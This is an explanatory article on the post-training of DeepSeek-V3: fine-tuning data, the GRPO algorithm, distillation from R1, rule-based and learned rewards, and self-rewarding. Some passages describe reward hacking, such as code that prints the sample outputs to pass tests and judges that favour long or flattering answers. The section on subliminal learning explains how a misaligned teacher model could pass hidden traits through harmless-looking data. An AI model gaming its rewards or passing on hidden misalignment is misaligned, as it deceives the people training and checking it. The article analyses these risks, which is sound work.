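# Post-training in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report: fine-tuning data, reward models and distillation from R1

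## DeepSeek's post-training before V3: separate safety data and the GRPO algorithm

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. It has 671 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a routing step selects a few sub-networks, called experts, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mostly covers architecture, hardware and pre-training. Section 5 covers post-training, which turned the pre-trained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into the assistant DeepSeek-V3. It describes fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples and then reinforcement learning, and ends with benchmark results and a short discussion.

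DeepSeek reports that post-training used 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours in V3's full training run, or about 0.2%. These figures exclude earlier research and trial experiments. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that post-training compute had grown to more than 10% of pre-training compute.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training only teaches a network to predict the next token of existing text, so a pre-trained model may continue a user's question instead of answering it. Given "A recipe for four people needs 300 grams of rice. How much do I need for six?", it may answer, list more ingredients, or write another exercise. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition mathematics questions to several pre-trained models and had GPT-4o-mini classify each response as an answer or a continuation. Given only the question,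 DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. It answered more often when they put the question in a template for a conversation between a user and an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers, which makes answering its normal behaviour. For the rice question, the example answer might be just "450 grams", or it might include the working, 300 ÷ 4 = 75 grams per person and 75 × 6 = 450. A model trained on many examples that include the working will write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. SFT is limited because the model can only copy what is in the examples. In the revised paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek notes that human-written answers often omit the steps where a solver checks and reconsiders.

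In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score the rice question by checking the final line for "450", and this kind of score is called a rule-based reward. For qualities that such a program can't judge, such as a clear explanation or a pleasant tone, developers use a reward model, a network that has learned to score answers, often from examples in which one answer is marked as better than another. DeepSeek used both kinds of score for V3.

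A helpfulness score does not measure whether an answer is safe. If a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and how to make more of it, the most complete answer is a harmful one. Developers can keep safety examples and safety scores separate so that they can count, weight and test them on their own. DeepSeek did this for R1, training one reward model for helpfulness on pairs of answers to the same prompt and another for safety on single answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and the matching model supplied its reward. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user would read, while the safety model also scored the reasoning.

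That account dates from after V3. For V3, DeepSeek gives only a total of 1.5 million examples across "multiple domains", with no figure for safety. Section 5 also does not describe the safety data used for the company's earlier general models, DeepSeek LLM (January 2024) and DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024), so readers cannot tell from it whether V3 kept, changed or dropped any of those safety examples.

DeepSeek's specialist papers of 2024 give more detail, at least about correctness. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming model that the company released in June. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 20,000 code examples and 30,000 mathematics examples, plus a sample of DeepSeek-V2's instruction data to preserve general ability. For RL, the company gathered about 40,000 prompts, with test cases for each programming prompt. It trained a reward model on the test results instead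 of using them directly as the reward, because some problems had too few tests to catch wrong programs. The reward model outperformed the raw pass-or-fail signal on DeepSeek's in-house programming problems. For V3, six months later, the company went back to direct checks wherever it could use them.

### How GRPO works

The same paper confirms that DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 both used the RL algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek also adopted for V3. The company had introduced GRPO in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that was widely used to train language models.

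PPO needs a second network, called a value model or critic, to estimate at each token how much reward the finished answer will earn. Subtracting this estimate from the reward the answer actually earns gives the advantage, which shows whether the model did better or worse than expected. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

DeepSeek objected to the value model because it is usually about as large as the model being trained, which adds heavily to memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward normally arrives only at the last one. The R1 paper adds that long chains of thought make this harder, because the model may later contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward.

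GRPO does without the value model. For each prompt $q$ the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The group's average reward serves as the expectation, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

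If the model gives eight answers to the earlier rice question and two of them reach 450 grams, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so when correct answers are rare, as here, each gets a strong push upward and the wrong ones share an equal push downward.

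If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so code normally adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing about the question from such a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these groups "silent", and DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, filters them out with a method called dynamic sampling.

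This is one reason to use large groups. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all its answers will be wrong 92% of the time in a group of eight, 85% in a group of 16 (the size DeepSeek used for R1) and 53% in a group of 64 (the size used in *DeepSeekMath*). The risk that every answer is wrong is also a reason to fine-tune first, since RL has nothing to reinforce until the model gets some answers right.

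The advantages then enter the objective that training maximizes. In the V3 report it reads

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated it. DeepSeek writes this fraction out in full instead of using a symbol. A ratio of 1.5 means the answer has become 50% more likely.

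The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the ratio is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. A correct rice answer with advantage 1.73 and ratio 1.5 would contribute 2.60 without the clip. With the clip, it contributes 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, because the formula takes the smaller value. Raising the answer's probability further no longer increases the objective. Similarly, once a wrong answer's ratio has fallen below 0.8, lowering its probability further does not increase the objective. But if a wrong answer has become more likely, the formula takes the unclipped value, so the full correction still applies.

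The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning. DeepSeek estimates the distance, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as

$$\mathbb{D}_{KL} = s_i - \log s_i - 1$$

where $s_i$ (again shorthand) is the probability of answer $i$ under the reference model, divided by its probability under the model in training. The expression is zero when the two models give an answer the same probability and positive otherwise; if the reference gives it twice the probability, the value is 0.31. The penalty matters most with a learned reward model, whose scores become unreliable as answers move away from the kind it trained on. PPO normally subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it in the objective directly, which keeps the advantage simple. DeepSeek also suspects that PPO's version discourages long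 answers, because the penalties add up token by token.

The V3 report gives no values for $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ or the group size, and DeepSeek's other papers use widely different settings. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 for the mathematics model and 0.001 for R1. The mathematics model made only one update per batch of answers, so the ratio was still 1 at the time of the update and clipping had no effect. For R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10. Taken literally, this sets the upper limit at 11 and removes the lower one, since a ratio cannot be negative.

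### Does GRPO beat PPO?

GRPO training raised the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model also gained four points on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark whose questions were not in the RL data. DeepSeek did not report a PPO run on the same model for comparison, so these results are stronger evidence for RL in general than for GRPO.

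The revised R1 paper compared PPO and GRPO directly by training a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on MATH with each algorithm. PPO's λ setting controls how much the advantage relies on the value model's intermediate predictions rather than the answer's final reward. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly matched it at 1.0. At 1.0 the value model supplies only a baseline, as the group average does in GRPO, so the result fits DeepSeek's complaint that value models predict poorly partway through an answer.

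DeepSeek concludes only that GRPO is the more practical choice, because it needs less tuning and no second large network. The evidence comes from one task and one fairly small model, so it cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

### Later corrections

In March 2025 Liu and colleagues argued that both divisions in GRPO distort training. One of them, division by the answer's length, does not appear in the V3 formula above. In *DeepSeekMath* the ratio applies to each token separately, and the objective averages over the tokens of an answer. If two wrong answers to the rice problem have 50 and 500 tokens, and both have an advantage of −0.58, each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty on a token of the short one. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and, by the same arithmetic, shorter answers among the correct ones.

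R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL alone, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, and many readers took this as a sign of deepening thought. Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias may account for part of the increase. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) separately reaches the same diagnosis from experiments in which training on incorrect answers contributed significantly to the extra length. Several popular open-source versions of PPO had the same flaw before GRPO existed. They also divided by length, although the PPO formula, as Liu and colleagues state it, does not call for this.

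The other distortion comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the group's update. If only one is correct, it is 0.33, and the update triples. Questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore gain weight relative to those in between. Liu and colleagues proposed removing both divisions and called this version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

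It is unclear whether V3 had the length bias. Its printed formula treats each answer as a unit and does not divide by length. The R1 paper prints the same formula but discusses clipping of individual tokens, which suggests that DeepSeek was using the formula as shorthand for the per-token version. The printed formula does divide by the standard deviation, so the difficulty bias applies to V3 either way.

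How much these biases hurt results in practice is also unsettled, and the experiments cited here are far below V3's scale. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that removing the two divisions makes the updates noisier. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.06 from dropping the standard deviation, using an 8-billion-parameter model on a task far from mathematics. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which tested a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. The gap was no larger than the difference between the two runs, and training lasted only 80 steps.

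DeepSeek itself changed the formula. In the V3.2 report of December 2025, the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean, but the formula still divides by length.

| DeepSeek paper | Advantage | Division by answer length | KL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | reward minus mean, divided by std | yes | original |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | reward minus mean, divided by std | not in the printed formula | original |
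| *DeepSeek-R1* | reward minus mean, divided by std | not in the printed formula | original |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | reward minus mean | yes | corrected |

The last column concerns a bias in the gradient of DeepSeek's KL estimate. DeepSeek had described the estimate as unbiased, meaning correct on average, but training uses its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model, and that was biased. The problem is worst for tokens that are much less likely under the current model than under the reference. If a token has a probability of 10% under the reference and 0.01% under the current model, the original formula gives a push of 999 units back toward the reference, and the push grows without limit as the gap widens. DeepSeek's correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If those two are about equal, the push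 in this example falls to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. According to DeepSeek, the original version produced noisy updates that accumulated, lowered the quality of the model's answers and made training unstable. DeepSeek also found that a weak KL penalty, or none, worked better for mathematics.

The V3.2 report describes another fix for mixture-of-experts models like V3. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can route the same token to different experts. When that happens, training adjusts parameters that weren't used to generate the answer. DeepSeek now records the routing during generation and enforces it during training, which it describes as crucial for stability. It has done this since DeepSeek-V3-0324, the March 2025 update, so the original V3 presumably went through reinforcement learning without it.

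## December 2024: the fine-tuning data and distillation from R1

Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on 1.5 million examples. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that other models wrote all the answers. DeepSeek used one method to produce answers for reasoning tasks (mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles) and another for everything else, such as creative writing, role-play and simple questions.

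For the non-reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-V2.5, the company's previous general model, wrote the answers and human annotators checked their accuracy. V3 was therefore trained on a weaker model's answers for these tasks. DeepSeek does not say how many answers the annotators rejected, or how they judged accuracy in creative writing such as poems.

For reasoning data, DeepSeek had a stronger teacher model, an internal version of R1. R1's answers were usually right, but DeepSeek reports that they suffered from "overthinking, poor formatting, and excessive length". To combine R1's accuracy with the clarity and brevity of ordinary answers, DeepSeek trained an expert model for each domain, such as code or mathematics. It then used these models to generate V3's training examples, instead of training V3 directly on R1's answers.

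### One problem through the pipeline

DeepSeek published no example from V3's data, but *DeepSeek-R1* includes a competition problem from R1's fine-tuning data that can illustrate the steps. Let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

where the $a_k$ are positive numbers that add up to 17. For exactly one $n$, $S_n$ is a whole number. Which one?

A short solution treats each square root as the length of a sloping segment that rises $2k-1$ and runs $a_k$ across. Laid end to end, the segments rise a total of $1+3+\dots+(2n-1)=n^2$ and run a total of 17 across. The shortest path is a straight line of length $\sqrt{n^4+289}$. If that length is a whole number $m$, then $(m-n^2)(m+n^2)=289$. The only possible factors are 1 and 289, so $n^2=144$ and $n=12$.

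R1's answer takes a longer route to the same formula. It starts with the geometric picture and switches to calculus, followed by "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It then repeats the derivation and puts 12 back into the formula to confirm that the result is 145.

To train an expert model, DeepSeek turned each problem into two fine-tuning samples. One paired the problem with its "original response", presumably a conventional short solution, although DeepSeek does not say where these responses came from. The other paired the problem with R1's answer and added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) asking for reflection and verification. A model trained on both can learn to answer briefly by default and in R1's manner when the system prompt asks for it.

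Reinforcement learning then blended the two styles. The expert model wrote answers at a high temperature, which makes it pick less likely tokens more often, so its answers varied widely. Some would mix the styles; for example, a short solution might end by checking that $12^4+17^2=145^2$. DeepSeek does not describe the reward, but for a problem like this it could depend on whether the final answer is 12. If checking catches mistakes, answers that include a check get a higher reward on average, and training makes them more likely. DeepSeek reports that after hundreds of steps, the expert models used R1's patterns even without the system prompt.

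The last step was rejection sampling, in which the expert model wrote solutions and DeepSeek kept the good ones as training data for V3. A filter could easily discard any solution to this problem that did not end in 12. A solution that reached 12 by guessing the formula and trying values of $n$ until one worked would be harder to catch. DeepSeek says that its method produced concise and effective answers, but it does not give the criteria for keeping a solution.

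DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on the whole dataset for two epochs, or full passes. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell along a cosine curve from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. R1's later fine-tuning started at a rate ten times higher, 5 × 10⁻⁵. DeepSeek packed several examples into each training sequence to save space, and masked them from one another so that the model couldn't, for example, draw on an unrelated poem earlier in the sequence while learning to predict the solution to a mathematics problem.

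### What the ablation shows

DeepSeek tested the distillation data in one ablation, which used two versions of V2.5 instead of V3. The baseline learned from short chains of thought, and the other version learned from data that the expert models had written.

| Benchmark | Baseline score | Score with R1 distillation | Baseline average length | Average length with R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
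| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 74.6 | 83.2 | 769 | 1,510 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 31.1 | 37.4 | 718 | 783 |

On MATH-500, the distilled version solved 43 more of the 500 problems than the baseline, which cut errors by a third, but its answers were almost twice as long. No baseline wrote answers of that length without R1's help, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from R1's reasoning and how much from simply writing more. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose by a fifth while length rose by only 9%, so extra length is unlikely to explain most of that gain.

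DeepSeek gives no error bars. The released V2.5 scored 29.2 on the same LiveCodeBench test, about two points below the ablation's baseline. That gap is a rough guide to the noise, and the 6.3-point gain is well above it.

It is uncertain how much of this carried over to V3. DeepSeek says it chose settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length, but it gives neither the settings nor the length of V3's answers. It is also inconsistent about the scope of the distillation. Its description of the data includes logic puzzles, but its discussion of the ablation mentions only mathematics and coding.

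DeepSeek credits distillation for V3's strong mathematics results. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, V3 scored 39.2% and V2.5 scored 16.7%. But V3 also had a much better base model, which scored 61.6 on the MATH benchmark before any post-training, compared with 43.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Base.

The R1 paper reports that R1-Zero, which began its reinforcement learning from V3-Base, initially scored 15.6% on AIME. V3-Base was therefore already close to the finished V2.5, although R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens and DeepSeek limited V2.5 to 8,192. This suggests that much of V3's rise to 39.2% came from post-training. It does not show how much came from R1's data, because post-training also included ordinary examples and reinforcement learning. Measuring that would require post-training V3-Base without the R1 data, and DeepSeek reports no such run.

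Results from smaller models later suggested what V3 lost by keeping its answers short. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models directly on about 800,000 examples from R1's training data, without using expert models or reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math reached 55.5% on AIME 2024, well above V3, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters. However, the smaller model had a longer output limit and was already specialized in mathematics before this fine-tuning. V3 still scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 59.1% to 49.1%.

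### Does the cost include the teacher?

At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the 5,000 hours listed for V3's post-training cost $10,000. That figure excludes earlier research, but DeepSeek does not say whether it includes the internal R1, the expert models or generating the data.

V3's post-training budget of 5,000 GPU hours cannot include training R1, unless the internal version took far less compute than the released one. The R1 paper lists 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data.

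The expert models are harder to rule out. Pre-training V3 took 180 GPU hours per billion tokens. If fine-tuning ran at the same rate and the examples averaged 1,000 tokens (the real average is unpublished), two epochs would have taken 540 hours. That would leave more than 4,000 hours for reinforcement learning and perhaps some of the work on the expert models.

Adding all 147,000 GPU hours from the R1 paper would raise V3's total by only about 5%, but it would make the post-training cost 30 times as high. Counting all of those hours toward V3 would overstate its training cost, though, since R1 was also a product in its own right.

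### How V3 and R1 depend on each other

DeepSeek distilled V3 from an internal R1 model that existed before V3 was finished. It has not identified that model's version, size or base model. The R1 it released in January 2025 was a different version, which it trained from V3-Base rather than the finished V3.

The finished V3 still helped make the released R1. It rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning into readable text for R1's first round of fine-tuning and judged answers that a fixed rule could not check. DeepSeek also reused part of V3's non-reasoning data to train R1. Some text written by V2.5 may therefore have passed from V3's dataset into R1's, which DeepSeek also used to train small models.

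V3-Base may also have learned from outside models. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic data in pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Fuller disclosure for R1

DeepSeek does not disclose the number of safety examples in V3's fine-tuning data, the share of each domain, the source of the prompts, the wording of the system prompt, or the number of expert models and what they started from. The revised R1 paper gives much more detail about its 804,745 fine-tuning samples. In the table below, the counts and average lengths are DeepSeek's, and the shares are calculated from them.

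| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

General tasks make up more than a fifth of the samples but only 6% of the text. So even a breakdown of V3's 1.5 million examples by domain would not show how much of the text was reasoning data unless it also gave their lengths. Readers currently cannot tell whether reasoning data was a small part of V3's fine-tuning or most of it.

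The R1 paper also includes prompts and complete sample answers. According to DeepSeek, R1's mathematics data came only from competitions held before 2023, and the company removed text that overlapped with the benchmarks. These details make it easier to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. DeepSeek gives no comparable account of V3's fine-tuning data.

### Traits that pass through training data

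Distillation can also transfer traits that aren't visible in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows their method. The researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a student on the rest. In the original study, students trained this way sometimes took on the teacher's preference.

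*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect occurs not only with numbers but also with code and chains of thought, the kind of material V3 learned from. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the safety concern that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through examples that are all harmless. Checking whether an answer is correct, as in rejection sampling, would not detect this.

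Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. When they do, training the student on almost any of the teacher's output also makes the student more like the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on small models, most of them with 160 million parameters. The student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and in 19% when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their pre-training data. Among these students, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary,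 but it usually makes the effect much stronger.

The cause is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights, so ordinary fine-tuning of a full model may carry the risk too.

The risk for V3 depends on details that DeepSeek left out. V2.5 is a much smaller model with different weights, so hidden transfer from it should usually be weak. Transfer from the expert models would be stronger if DeepSeek trained them from V3-Base, but it does not say whether it did. R1 clearly meets the condition of shared starting weights, because DeepSeek collected its reasoning data from a model trained from V3-Base and then fine-tuned V3-Base again on that data. The strength of the effect in a model of V3's size is hard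 to predict, because most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences in small models, although the original study also found the effect in GPT-4o.

### Specialists in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek still trains a separate model for each domain, but it now combines them differently. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it used supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to train specialists from a base model in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into a single model through on-policy distillation. This replaced V3.2's single round of reinforcement learning on mixed domains.

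In V3's fine-tuning, the student copied finished solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and at each token the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, the same distance that GRPO's penalty estimates. Suppose the student is factoring $m^2-n^4$ and gives a plus sign 70% and a minus sign 30%, while the mathematics specialist gives them 95% and 5%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.32, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's.

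Unlike copying, on-policy distillation gives the student guidance on its own mistakes. V3's filtered data mostly contained successful solutions, so it offered less practice in recovering from errors. One form of on-policy distillation uses less compute by considering only the token the student wrote, but DeepSeek says this makes the updates noisy and often unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the student with the teacher across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. It also says the method avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixed reinforcement learning or from merging the weights of several models.

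Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation with the full vocabulary in small models, where it passed on animal preferences more consistently and with less training than text alone. When they compared only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. If V4's final model starts from the same base as its specialists, an unwanted trait in one of them could spread more easily than through V3's written examples.

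## December 2024: rule-based rewards, a trained reward model and the model as its own judge

After fine-tuning V3, DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs a score for every answer the model writes. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering, and no single method can score all of these. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes three sources of reward: fixed rules, a trained reward model, and V3's own votes.

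### Rules for answers a program can check

For mathematics problems with a definite result, DeepSeek required V3 to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box. To score the competition problem from the previous section, a program only has to find the box and compare its contents with 12. For some problems, the program must also recognize equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. When DeepSeek later filtered R1's training data, it used the algebra package SymPy to compare expressions.

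For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against test cases. In one problem printed in *DeepSeek-R1*, the program receives a word and a number *k* and must count the substrings that contain each of their letters exactly *k* times, with neighbouring letters at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and *k* = 2, the answer is 3 ("igig", "ee" and the whole word). The answer for the second sample input is 6. A program that ignores its input and prints 3 and then 6 would pass both samples, so a useful check needs many hidden cases.

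DeepSeek describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This is largely true for boxed answers, because confident prose can't make a wrong answer pass, although a wrong derivation can still end in the right number. For code, it depends on the tests, and DeepSeek had used a reward model for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 because the tests were sparse.

DeepSeek does not explain why it went back to direct checks for V3, but better tests may be part of the reason. For R1's data, it had DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs that generate test cases, threw out cases that known correct solutions failed, and selected those that exposed known incorrect solutions. It does not say whether V3's training used such tests.

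Rules cannot check the answers to many tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine. The R1 prompts included about 80,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, and another 66,000 general prompts that rules could not score. DeepSeek published no such breakdown for V3.

### The trained reward model

Some questions have a known answer that can be worded in many ways. Suppose the prompt is "Why does a steel ship float?" and the reference answer is that the hull displaces water weighing as much as the ship. A good answer might explain it by average density instead, and a program that matches text would reject it. V3's reward model checks whether the answer agrees with the reference.

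DeepSeek did not publish the prompt or format for this comparison. The R1 paper does include a prompt that DeepSeek gave V3 for a similar task when filtering R1's data. V3 receives the question, the reference and the answer, writes an analysis, and then labels the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

Other prompts have no reference. One of R1's sample prompts is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". A program can check the last four words but not the poem's quality. In such cases the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer.

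DeepSeek trained the reward model from fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies) of V3. The preference data included the reasoning behind each score as well as the score. A reward model trained only on scores may learn to reward something incidental, such as length, because a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't show the reason for it. A comment on a poem, such as "the ending fits, but the second verse breaks the rhyme", links the score to specific features of the poem.

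DeepSeek says this helps reduce reward hacking "in specific tasks", but does not name the tasks or report a test. It also does not say how much preference data it used, who or what wrote the reasoning, or whether the finished reward model writes out its reasoning before scoring.

### V3's own votes

For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used V3 as a judge. If the prompt is "How do I tell a friend that I can't come to her wedding?", V3 can assess the candidate answers several times, and DeepSeek uses the combined result as feedback. DeepSeek calls this self-rewarding.

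It is unclear how V3's voting fits with the trained reward model, which also scores prompts without a reference answer. The votes may have supplied preference data for that model, as they later did for R1's reward model. They may also have served directly as rewards.

DeepSeek's evidence that V3 is a good judge comes from RewardBench, which gives a judge a prompt and several answers, usually two, and measures how often it picks the one labeled as better. With two answers, random guessing would average 50%.

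| Category | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, six votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Chat-Hard | 76.1 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 91.1 | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| Average | 86.7 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 89.6 |

With a single judgment, V3 is about level with GPT-4o and behind Claude. With six votes, it is ahead of both on average, but DeepSeek did not use six votes for the other models, so the comparison is uneven. On safety, V3 stays below Claude even with voting.

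Voting reduces random errors but amplifies consistent biases. If V3 picks the better answer 70% of the time on some pair, a majority of six independent votes, with ties broken at random, picks it 84% of the time. But if a bias toward long or flattering answers makes V3 right only 30% of the time on another pair, voting lowers that to 16%.

V3's safety score of 89.5 measures how often it recognizes the better of several existing answers. The score does not measure how safely V3 behaves, because a model that judges answers well can still write a dangerous one when a user asks for it.

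The scores are also for the finished model, but the judge during training must have been an earlier version. DeepSeek does not report how well that version judged.

### Constitutional AI without a published constitution

DeepSeek says its self-rewarding follows "the constitutional AI approach", which Anthropic introduced in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to be harmless using a short list of human-written principles, the constitution, instead of human labels for harm.

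Their method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. If asked how to make poisonous gas from cleaning products, it might give a recipe, then note that the recipe could kill someone, and finally explain which products to keep apart. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model compares pairs of answers to harmful requests and chooses the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Humans still label the comparisons for helpfulness.

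V3's self-rewarding resembles the second stage because a model's judgments replace human ones. DeepSeek presents the method as a solution for "general scenarios" where hard-coded checks are impractical. It does not mention critique and revision, or discuss harmlessness in this context.

The bigger difference is that DeepSeek publishes no principles. It says that with "additional constitutional inputs" V3 can "optimize towards the constitutional direction", but it never defines these inputs. They could be written principles in the judge's prompt, or any supplementary information, since DeepSeek later praises combining such information with a language model as a source of feedback. Readers therefore can't tell whether V3's votes favoured honesty, harmlessness, a political line or good formatting.

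Bai and colleagues wanted to make the principles behind an AI system's behaviour more transparent, and to let developers change the objective without collecting new human labels. Self-rewarding without a published list of principles can still offer the second benefit, but it loses transparency, one of the main benefits of the original method.

### Did self-rewarding improve V3?

DeepSeek reports that the method significantly improved V3's performance in "subjective evaluations". It does not name these evaluations or compare V3 with a version trained without self-rewarding. The closest published evidence comes from two English benchmarks on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The table also includes R1's scores from the R1 paper.

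| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 76.2 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 85.2 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 70.0 |
| R1 before its last RL stage | 75.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

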